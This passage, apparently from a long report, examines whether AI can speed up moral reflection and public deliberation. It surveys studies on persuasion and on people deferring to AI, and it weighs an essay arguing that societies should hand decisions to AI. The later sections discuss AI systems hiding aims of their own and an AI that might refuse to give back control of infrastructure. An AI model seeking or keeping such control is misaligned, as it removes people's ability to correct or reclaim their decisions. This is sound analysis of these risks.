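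One reader replied that developers could build many models of philosophical reasoning, then compare them with each other and with careful human reasoning. The models would not have to give the same answer, as long as each rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai answered that all the models could fail on a class of problems that nobody had noticed and so nobody had tested. Dai would prefer to give a group of excellent philosophers and AI researchers a protected place to work, with no time pressure and the freedom to delegate to AI when they chose. That would be safer, but it does not aim to make reflection faster.

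Others, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, reject the sharp contrast with science. Williamson regards philosophy as one science among many, which advances through thousands of modest contributions. If he is right, the methods that automate other sciences may automate philosophy too. The retreat from logical positivism gives him some support, since it shows that philosophical arguments sometimes end. But a society that relies on false ethics may notice nothing wrong, unlike engineers who rely on false physics and soon find that their machines don't work.

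Dai hopes people will come to understand philosophy as well as they now understand mathematics and science. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attempts a first step. It treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into useful concepts, and proposes to formalise it. Such a theory might help an AI system distinguish "can suffer" from "is human" as reasons for protecting children, but it would not establish which should matter.

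Carlsmith replies that people don't need to solve these problems in advance. He expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He also points out that societies get moral questions wrong all the time and carry on. A philosophical mistake is disastrous only if it sends a society permanently down the wrong path, so people need to get the next few steps right and keep the ability to change course.

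This answers Dai for options that a society can undo. If a country allows the pig experiments and later decides they were wrong, it can stop them, though the deaths of the pigs would still be a real loss. The reply is less reassuring about irreversible options, such as Carlsmith's examples of early decisions about settling space and about world government after advanced AI arrives.

### How good AI moral reasoning is now

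Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers, but above those of most undergraduates. This is one reader's impression. A fairer comparison would hide which answers came from people, though graders may still prefer a clear, confident answer to a better one.

Consistency is easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. She can ask a model whether scientists may use the 500 pigs, then whether they should refuse to use them and forgo the treatment, and check that the answers agree. Models could well fail, since changes in order or wording swayed their verdicts on research proposals and shareholder votes. But a model could also pass by being consistently wrong. Bentham's Bulldog notes that careful reflection might only make a person's or a machine's beliefs fit together, and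 if the starting beliefs were mistaken, the result would be too.

It is hard to tell whether talking to an AI system makes people's views more considered or only different. People's views shifted in the experiments on public deliberation, but the cause could have been better reasons, a wish to fit in or skilful wording. Researchers could learn more by testing whether people can explain the best case against their new view, and whether they still hold that view months later.

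Carlsmith describes a deeper difficulty, which is that a very capable AI system might foresee that a person would answer yes to a moral question if it were explained one way and no if it were explained another. Its choice of explanation would then largely settle her answer, even if the system were trying to be neutral. Human teachers face a milder version of this problem because they can't predict their students nearly as well. Carlsmith thinks people don't understand well which kinds of influence count as manipulation, so they couldn't simply give the system a rule to follow.

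AI help might also weaken the abilities that reflection needs. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, using tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. People given an AI assistant did better while they had it. When the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, these people did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The researchers suspect that using AI leads people to expect immediate answers.

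A calculator can replace most of a person's skill at arithmetic with little loss, but someone working out whether she should accept the pig experiments has to keep thinking about an uncomfortable question, and people who give up sooner would probably reflect less. An assistant that asked questions without giving a verdict might do less harm, since the researchers blame systems that supply complete answers at once. The trials measured the effects of a short session, so they don't show whether months of use would make the damage worse or whether people would recover.

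### The long reflection

Some philosophers think humanity should undertake a long reflection, a period in which it settles its values before taking irreversible steps such as spreading through space. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) traces how estimates of its length have shrunk. When William MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere that year suggested it might take a million years. By 2026, Torges's impression was that people in the field were seriously considering weeks or months.

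The estimates fell because people began to assume that AI would do much of the work. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the world will not pause for 1,000 years while people think, but argues that something like a long reflection could be fairly short once AI can do enormous amounts of intellectual labour.

A shorter period would also answer some practical objections. The summary of Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could sustain 10,000 years of reflection without harming the people who lived through it. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting with a pause of perhaps one month and letting decision-makers extend it if they need longer. The process might end within months if they relied on AI advisers, but it might take thousands of years if they insisted on going through all of it themselves.

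Torges thinks the short estimates confuse two activities, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means coming to hold more accurate factual beliefs. AI can speed this up enormously, although people need time to digest what it finds unless they simply defer to it. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, which Torges argues AI cannot do for anyone.

He imagines an AI system that runs a vast number of simulations of him and reports what a wiser version of him would value. It might tell him that after enough reflection he would want to fill the world with a particular crystal structure, or that he would give up his desire for revenge. There are many ways to simulate a wiser self, and if their results disagreed, he would have to choose which to believe. Even if they agreed, hearing the result would not change what he wants, because that change comes from experiences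 and choices he would not have gone through.

A prediction about his future choice would not help much either. If he is told that he will choose X, the forecast can be accurate only if he still chooses X after hearing it. Either he would have chosen X anyway, and the forecast did not help him, or the forecast caused the choice. He could let an AI system decide for him, but he would first have to choose whether it should act on his present values, the values he might come to hold, or its best estimate of the moral truth.

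Torges extends the argument to people who believe in objective moral facts. Learning such a fact doesn't necessarily make a person care about it, especially if it seems alien or abhorrent to her. To care about it, she would have to understand it deeply or become a different sort of person, and she might choose not to try.

He makes a strong case that AI could not deliver finished values, but he says less about how much AI could speed up the change itself. He allows that AI could act as a mentor, coach or friend, and a good mentor can save someone years of confusion. Over three weekends with other residents, Hillary Moralez changed her mind about Snohomish County's use of AI. She may have learned only that AI was useful for things like translation, which Torges would count as learning. But the line between learning and this kind of change is not always clear. A person who spends a day with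 pigs may learn how they behave and come to care about them at the same time.

The dispute with Bentham's Bulldog partly depends on whether different ways of reflecting lead to the same values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if moral truths are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection, AI could discover them, because one can in principle check what a person would care about in other circumstances. Suppose a thousand simulations of a person, each reflecting in a different way, all came to oppose the pig experiments. She would have good reason to take that seriously before she felt the same way, much as people take a doctor's advice before they feel ill. If the simulations split evenly, she would know more about her options but be no closer to an answer.

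### What AI could compress

AI could greatly shorten the intellectual part of reflection. A person thinking about the pig experiments could have the main arguments on each side within minutes, at whatever level she found useful. AI could also write imagined cases that test her reasons. These might involve pigs under anaesthetic, an animal that can't feel pain, or experiments that would benefit other pigs. If she gave a minute to each of 30 cases, she could find out in half an hour which of her principles conflict. That might otherwise take her a term of seminars.

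Imagined cases can come fairly close to experience. Snohomish residents acted out a heart-attack call to an AI phone system in an afternoon, rather than waiting for a real emergency. But people can misjudge how an option will feel once it is part of their lives, and Stocker raises the possibility that moral philosophy needs real situations to work on. Oderberg (2026), in *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, recalls Wittgenstein's suggestion that philosophers should greet one another with "Take your time!" He complains that people today value products over the process of making them. But time alone doesn't produce wisdom, since people can hold an opinion for decades without examining it.

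Living with an option takes as long as its effects take to appear. If parents adopted a new way of raising children, it would take about 18 years to learn what kind of adults it produces and whether those adults are glad of it. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, 180 years' worth of other developments would arrive in that time. People can live with several new options at once, but they would then find it harder to tell which one had changed them.

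Some moral change also happens because one generation replaces another. If adult life runs from 18 to 80 and the population is stable, about 1.6% of adults are replaced each year. The whole adult population turns over at least once in a century, but only about 16% of it does in a decade. So if a century of change were compressed into ten years, most of the adults judging the new options would have grown up before any of them existed.

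This would not obviously be worse. Younger people may accept a practice because they have thought about it or only because they have never known anything else, and a society that waits for its critics to die has not answered them. But older people who cannot imagine living with an option may judge it badly too. If a society can reverse an option, it could let some people try it and listen to them before deciding for everyone. Decisions about who may settle space or how to govern the world might not allow such a trial, so the people making them would have to rely on arguments and imagination.

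## Does faster deliberation move judgment from people to AI?

People who cannot try an option before deciding on it have to rely on arguments, and AI systems could soon write most of those. In nearly all the speed-ups described so far, AI does some of the searching, forecasting, drafting or arguing, and people approve the result. Their approval means little if they would have approved almost anything the AI gave them. In a transfer of judgment, people still approve decisions, but AI systems determine what they approve. The main objection to speeding up deliberation with AI is that speed could cause such a transfer even if nobody intended it.

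### From too little time to automatic approval

The argument has four steps:

1. People have a fixed number of hours for public questions.
2. As more options arrive, each one gets fewer of those hours.
3. AI fills the gap by choosing what people see, framing the question and recommending an answer.
4. People who have had too little time to form their own view approve the recommendation, so decisions follow the AI's output.

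Suppose a city council and its staff can spend 1,000 hours a year judging major options. If ten options arrive, each gets 100 hours. The evidence on one option might run to 200,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute could finish in about 13 hours, leaving 87 for hearings, questions and argument. If 1,000 options arrive, each gets one hour, enough for a person to read 7.5% of the evidence with no time left to discuss it. The council would more likely spend that hour on a short AI summary that ends with a recommendation.

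A country could increase the hours available for deliberation by recruiting far more citizens for assemblies than any country does now, and people might have more free time if AI took over some of their paid work. But the council would need a hundred times as many hours to give each of 1,000 options the attention it gave each of ten.

It could also give some options more time than others. If it spent one minute on each of the 1,000, it could pick out the ten that matter most in under 17 hours and still have about 98 hours for each of them. This is the best reply to the argument about hours, and legislatures already do something similar. But a councillor can read only about 250 words in a minute, so whoever writes those words has a large say in which options look important. For example, an accurate description of rental scooters in 2018 as a new way to hire a small vehicle would have been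 unlikely to put them in anyone's top ten.

### When the judge resembles the maker

The AI systems that help people judge options may be the same ones that produced them, or closely related systems trained on much the same text, so they might share the producer's errors. A system that designs an option has presumably already discarded the versions in which it detected a fault. The remaining faults are mostly ones it cannot detect, and a copy of the system would probably miss them too.

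Suppose AI systems design 1,000 options, of which 100 have a serious flaw. A checker that misses one flaw in ten lets ten flawed options through. If a second checker is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only one gets past both. Now suppose 30 of the flaws come from a blind spot that the designer and both checkers share. The first checker lets through those 30 and seven others, and the second brings the total down only to about 31. More checkers with the same blind spot would still leave those 30.

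The value of AI checking therefore depends on how much of the error is shared, and the evidence on that is indirect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote questions about small visual details in films, which online text rarely mentions, and tried them on leading models from three companies. The models often got the others right, but all three failed on the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives. They probably all failed because hardly anyone had written the answer down. Models may share errors about a really new option too, since little has been written about it.

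Checkers do much better when they work differently from the designer. The proof checker Lean does not share a language model's blind spots. AI systems can also catch mistakes that people miss, as Axiom Math's did in published papers. Human experts share blind spots too, since they read the same textbooks. But a council that uses a model to compare options the same model designed would be relying on the weakest kind of check.

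The developer may also have an interest in the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose products, some of them sponsored. About 22% of those using an ordinary search page chose a sponsored product. With a chatbot that only listed the sponsored products first, 27% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored products, 55.5% chose one, even though the researchers had labelled those products and told participants that the chatbot would promote some of them. People who had heard the sales pitch valued their choices at least as highly as those who hadn't.

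In that experiment, the order in which the AI showed items mattered much less than what it argued for. This may understate how much selection matters in public decisions, because a councillor can't look over 200,000 words the way a shopper can look over a short list. An AI developer would also have an obvious interest in how its own model described a proposal to regulate AI companies, even if it sold no sponsored policies.

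### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar case about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers cannot ignore them for long. The paper gives the example of states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

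The need for people to do the thinking in lawmaking also protects deliberation, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Drafters, lawyers, officials and committee staff all work on a bill, and any of them may notice a problem, object or tell a journalist. If AI does their work, the bill moves faster and fewer people can object. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still formally decide, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens would still vote, but anyone who wanted to review the AI's reasoning might need AI to understand it.

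Judgment could move from people to AI without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the shift, because organisations that keep people closely involved will be slower than those that don't. A city that takes a year to judge a new technology may lose investment to one that takes a week. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can use some of the money to influence the laws and opinions that might have restrained them.

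Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that acted in their best interests. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. Once AI reliably chose better than people, anyone who kept deciding for themselves would get worse results. Most people would stop, and would gradually lose the ability to decide well. The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at a very wide range of decisions, including ones about what to value, where people don't agree on what "better" means.

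These arguments describe where incentives lead but don't measure how strong those incentives are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. A few visible failures, like that of the sepsis tool, might interrupt the process. But a single council could hand over its judgment long before a whole society did, by getting used to approving summaries. Researchers can test whether people who have AI advice stop judging for themselves.

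### Do people accept wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest had a chatbot they could use or ignore. The researchers had set the chatbot, without telling participants, to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time.

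Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

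Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested whether the effect depended on circumstances. The table gives the share of puzzles people answered correctly.

| Circumstances | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle (AI columns: frequent AI users only) | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Small rewards, and feedback after each puzzle | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

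People had reason to rely on the AI. If a is the share of cases in which it was right, the average score in the first experiment would have been 71.0a + 31.5(1 − a), which exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone whenever a is above about 0.36. Even an AI that was wrong more often than right could have helped, because the puzzles mislead people so reliably. But a council should worry that people followed wrong advice nearly as readily as right advice.

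If a shortage of time made people lean on AI, those with only 30 seconds per puzzle should have consulted it more often. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people with no limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often. The time limit did make people worse at solving puzzles alone. Under time pressure, frequent AI users still did well when the AI was right, but solved only one puzzle in eight when it was wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hurried people's decisions depend heavily on the AI's quality, but not the claim that hurry makes them consult it more. However, solving a puzzle in 30 seconds is a poor model of considering a policy for an hour.

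About a third of the people in the timed experiment used the AI once or never, and their scores did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI was right. People who trusted AI more tended to use and follow it more. A council would probably include both people who trust AI and sceptics, which is some protection if the sceptics speak up.

Suppose the same rates held for public options and AI gave bad advice on 50 of 1,000 options. If people accepted wrong advice 80% of the time, they would catch ten of the bad recommendations and approve 40. With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42% of wrong answers, so they would catch 21 and approve 29. Human review would therefore still help, but much less than the council might suppose if it knew only that people had reviewed every decision.

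### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes people don't yet know enough to judge a new option, and the right response is to say so. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less willing to do that. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six of the film questions, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that got almost every question wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible trust in a good adviser.

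In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, with the rate falling from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average ratings rose from about 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When they reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. Those without AI declined 41% of the time, up from 32%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments, but they did not find this. The payments made both groups slightly more cautious, but AI made people much less cautious even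 when money was at stake.

Councillors deciding about a power station would surely take more care than people answering film trivia for 10 cents. They would also know that the AI could be wrong, but presumably many of the participants knew that too. The finding still matters for deliberation because a fluent summary of weak evidence looks much like a fluent summary of strong evidence. If an AI always supplies an answer, people may not notice when they lack one themselves, which is the most useful signal that an option needs more time.

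### How well AI persuades

So far the AI only had to offer an answer, but it could also argue for one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to win them over to a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

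Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Giving the models personal information made them less than one point more persuasive, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's psychology. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Instructions to do this made them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive, but also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o, for example, made accurate claims 62% of the time with these instructions and 78% without them.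 The false claims were apparently a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. If each claim took three minutes to check, checking them all would take over an hour, compared with nine minutes for the conversation. Maintainers face a similar backlog with reports of software flaws, but here the backlog belongs to one person, who may not know it exists.

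Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They paid the debaters to research the issues for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

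Speed explained most of the AI's advantage. Debaters wrote 54-word replies in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A council with an hour for each option would want AI because it can deliver so much information so quickly, which also makes it hard to resist.

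These results come from AI systems that argued for one side. A system instructed to present both sides would probably shift people's opinions less, and in no single direction. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations could change what people did, but the conversations that most changed their opinions were not the ones that most changed their behaviour. One approach was among the best at shifting attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. A deliberating group may be different, since its members vote on the question they have been discussing, often the same day.

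Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so a change of mind does not always mean that judgment has moved to the AI. Someone who changes her view after learning true and relevant facts from an AI system has deliberated well. But a person who has taken in 22 claims without checking them cannot tell whether she has done this.

### What happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary AI use rather than experiments designed to reveal an effect. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

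The researchers use the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead this person, for instance by describing the forest as scrubland. It could press them into a value judgment that isn't really theirs, such as putting economic needs first. Or it could write a public comment for them that doesn't express their position. The models rated each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions in these ways.

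Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In many of these, the AI confirmed a user's existing suspicions, such as an elaborate story of persecution. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

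The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed one taking an action that didn't reflect their values. For example, some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, because the words didn't feel like their own. They found no such signs for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because people seldom go back to a chatbot to report a regret, and many may never notice that their views have changed.

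Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but higher when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. A developer that trained its models to earn good ratings would therefore get no warning about false beliefs, and might make them more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such responses.

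These numbers are reassuring about whether AI is already replacing human judgment across the board, but they are less informative about deliberation. The researchers were looking for people who had handed large parts of their lives to an AI system, and a conversation in which someone asks for advice but keeps the final say would count as mild. A councillor who approves 1,000 sensible recommendations in a row would look much like that person. The conversations also come from a single company's service, and the researchers studied each one in isolation, so they could not see whether habits formed. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why.

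### When people keep judging

AI help does not always weaken judgment. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given rewards and feedback rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people given neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. In Argyle and colleagues' study of political conversations, an AI assistant suggested wording without changing people's positions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, although chatbots have also talked people into them.

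Part of the difference comes from what people ask the AI to do. The assistant in the political conversations helped people say what they already thought, whereas the persuaders argued for a set conclusion. The same model could do either, and a user may not know which it has been instructed to do.

Whether judgment moves to AI also depends on which part of the thinking people keep. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without that loss, which the paper attributes to students still doing the reasoning. A council that asks AI to total the costs of a scooter ban still has to decide whether to impose one, but a council that asks AI whether to ban scooters and adopts the answer has handed over that decision.

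Limited tasks are harder to separate from judgment in deliberation than in mathematics. A summary of 200,000 words determines which considerations the council will weigh, so anyone who delegates the summary also delegates some of the judgment, even if they don't notice.

People also do better when they can find out that the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants could check a puzzle by thinking about it, and in the feedback condition they learned after each answer whether they were right. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could not work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning, and got no such feedback. Paying them improved their results only a little. The experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that being able to discover a mistake helps more than being paid.

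Public options also differ in whether careful thought can reveal an AI's errors. A councillor can find a contradiction in a budget by reading it carefully, as with the puzzles. A forecast of how a new technology will change family life in 20 years is more like the film questions, because no amount of thought will reveal the answer. By the time people learn whether the forecast was right, they may have approved thousands of other options with the help of the same systems. People are therefore often least able to notice that they have stopped using their own judgment on the options that need it most.

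### Don't people already rely on experts?

Hardly anyone judges public questions unaided. If relying on advisers transfers judgment to them, people have been transferring it for centuries. Legislators vote on bills that their staff have summarised, patients follow doctors' advice, and voters elect representatives so that they don't have to study every issue. Even Snohomish County's assembly relied on experts whom other people had chosen. Like AI, human advisers decide what to show, frame the question and recommend an answer. They also have interests, and some are very persuasive.

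The reply is right that relying on others is compatible with judging for oneself. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself, and they compare AI systems with doctors. A doctor controls access to medicines and largely determines how patients understand their own illness, so the potential for harm is high, but whether harm occurs depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best. This is why medicine has developed long ethical training and a principle of respect for patients' choices. They also think losing a skill need not matter, since someone who navigates by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars can still choose where to go.

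AI advisers differ from human ones partly in speed. While a human adviser spends a week writing a briefing, the minister has time to hear from someone else. In the persuasion experiments, AI produced words more than 500 times as fast as the debaters, so it can answer an objection before the person raising it has finished thinking it through. It can also produce a recommendation on each of 1,000 options. A human staff would have covered a few dozen, and the minister could have noticed that nobody had looked at the rest.

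AI advice may also be far more uniform than human advice. Suppose 100 cities judge the same option, and each has a human adviser who independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. About ten cities will make a mistake, and they can learn from the other 90. If all 100 cities instead consult the same AI system, and it is also wrong 10% of the time, the average number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that every city gets it wrong and none has a better result for the others to learn from. Human professions can be uniform too, and cities could use different models, though models from different companies may fail on the same questions.

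People also have ways of checking on human advisers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can question officials and hold them to account, whereas an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for a person to review meaningfully. An official can lose her job or reputation, has to live under the policy she recommended, and may have rivals eager to expose her mistakes. Voters can remove representatives. These checks are imperfect, and lobbyists sometimes write bills, but they give advisers a reason to be careful.

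In other respects, AI advisers are easier to check than human ones. Unlike a human, an AI adviser can answer the same question 1,000 times, with small changes in wording, without remembering its earlier answers. Researchers used a similar method to show that AI advice on shareholder votes was inconsistent. A human expert might be just as inconsistent without anyone finding out. But this testing takes time, and a council with one hour for each option would have to use part of that hour for it or leave it to another AI system.

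## Would it matter if AI did the judging?

If AI systems judge options better than people do, a council that approves AI recommendations unread may get better decisions than it would have made on its own. Some people conclude that society should openly give AI this role. This would differ from a transfer of judgment because people would choose it and stop claiming to make the decisions themselves.

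### The case for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can train AI systems to be compassionate and scrupulous. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Superintelligent systems would also do better on hard practical problems, such as how to divide up space without wasting most of its resources on competition. And when technology changes quickly, some decisions may be needed faster than any person can make them. This need for speed is a reason to let AI decide, whereas its virtue and intellect are reasons to take its advice, which people need time to consider.

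People could instead stay in charge and have AI advise them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this would be best for a while, as it was in chess, where a person working with a program could for a time beat a stronger program. But once AI is clearly better, a human veto would mostly replace good decisions with worse ones, as a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would.

People also tend to take the moral advice they like. If an AI adviser pointed out ten serious moral mistakes, a government might correct only the six that are cheap or popular to correct. The other four, which it least wants to correct, may be the worst. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of wild animal suffering, which most people would probably keep ignoring no matter what an AI system told them.

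The proposal is limited to AI systems that revise their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog fears systems that lock in present-day morality, because any past society that had done the same would have locked in serious wrongs. The AI systems would act on moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they would follow a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection, with each view given influence in proportion to its support. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without this guidance would achieve less than 10% of what the compromise would, or under 1% of the best. Both guesses depend on the idea that most future value lies in filling space with happy digital minds.

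Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only if the AI systems met six conditions:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that the systems are not hiding aims of their own. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they could have misbehaved, or from research that examines their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** They care about finding moral truths, and they sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could compare them with the best human philosophers.
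- **No lock-in:** They remain willing to change their values.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. Current models don't meet this condition.
- **Intelligence:** They are capable enough for the decisions they would take over, and far superior to people before they take over most of them.
- **Testing:** They have made lower-stakes decisions well, such as those involved in running a company. There has also been a period in which people made high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

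These conditions protect people only if somebody checks in time that they are met. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to have a chance to do this even if AI gains influence gradually, because giving AI control of the legal system would take a deliberate decision. But if councils were already used to approving AI summaries, there might be little control left to hand over by then.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a handoff is less unusual for a democracy than it sounds. Voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and each generation leaves the future to the next without knowing what its successors will value. One way to hand off would be to give political rights to AI systems with their own interests, and these systems could eventually outnumber human voters. But voters can remove representatives at the next election, so a handoff would resemble representation only if people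 could regularly dismiss the AI.

### Who could check the AI, and who would control it?

One of several objections in the comments on Forethought's site came from a reader who asked an AI system for a critique of the essay, which called the lack of any agreed test for moral judgment fatal. Philosophers disagree about population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, so nobody has the correct answers to check an AI system's work against. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the claim is conditional, and that people should hand off only once they have good assurance that the systems reason well. The ladder and Shulman's plan are ways of getting that assurance without knowing the answers, but both have serious gaps.

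The chess comparison fails here. A beginner can tell that Carlsen is the better player because he wins, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won. If one society followed its AI's advice about wild animals and another rejected it, each could believe it had done the right thing, and there would be nothing like a chess result to show which was right.

The conditions also weaken the argument from speed. A society would gain most from fast AI judgment when options were arriving fastest, but that is also when it would have had the least time to test the systems. Bentham's Bulldog says that people will surely know in, say, 500 years whether they have solved alignment, but he is mainly asking whether to hand off, not when. For a society with a growing backlog, the difficult part is deciding when to hand off.

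A trustworthy AI system might not stay trustworthy, because whoever controlled it would control its decisions. One reader pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI system in a way that nobody can rewrite a person. They could build a virtuous system, wait until the public trusted it, and then change it. If AI systems could vote, their owners could also create many of them to vote in the owners' interests.

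Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an international project could build the systems, or that governments could act only on plans that leading models from several companies all supported, with investigators checking for collusion. The reader thought a conspiracy would still be fairly easy, because it would need only a few people. When Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems under a company's influence would not be virtuous, the reader replied that whoever controls a virtuous system could still change it later.

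The reader seems right about this. If the chance of such a takeover were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. Human institutions also face this risk, but a plotter normally has to capture courts, ministries and newspapers one at a time. If one AI system ran all of them, the plotter would only need to capture that system.

Governments could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a government that depended on one AI provider could be blackmailed, or could lose the service if the provider went bankrupt. They add that widespread use of the same AI system could remove much of the variety in moral outlook among civil servants.

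### Could people take power back?

A handoff might be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to include a legal way for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. The AI-written critique objects that no legal procedure could force a far more intelligent system to give up power if it already controlled the infrastructure.

A better reply, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that human control can also have permanent effects, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep power this year can hand it over next year, whereas after a handoff the AI would largely determine whether they could get it back. Waiting is also risky, because people might make their own irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

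### Would people still lose something?

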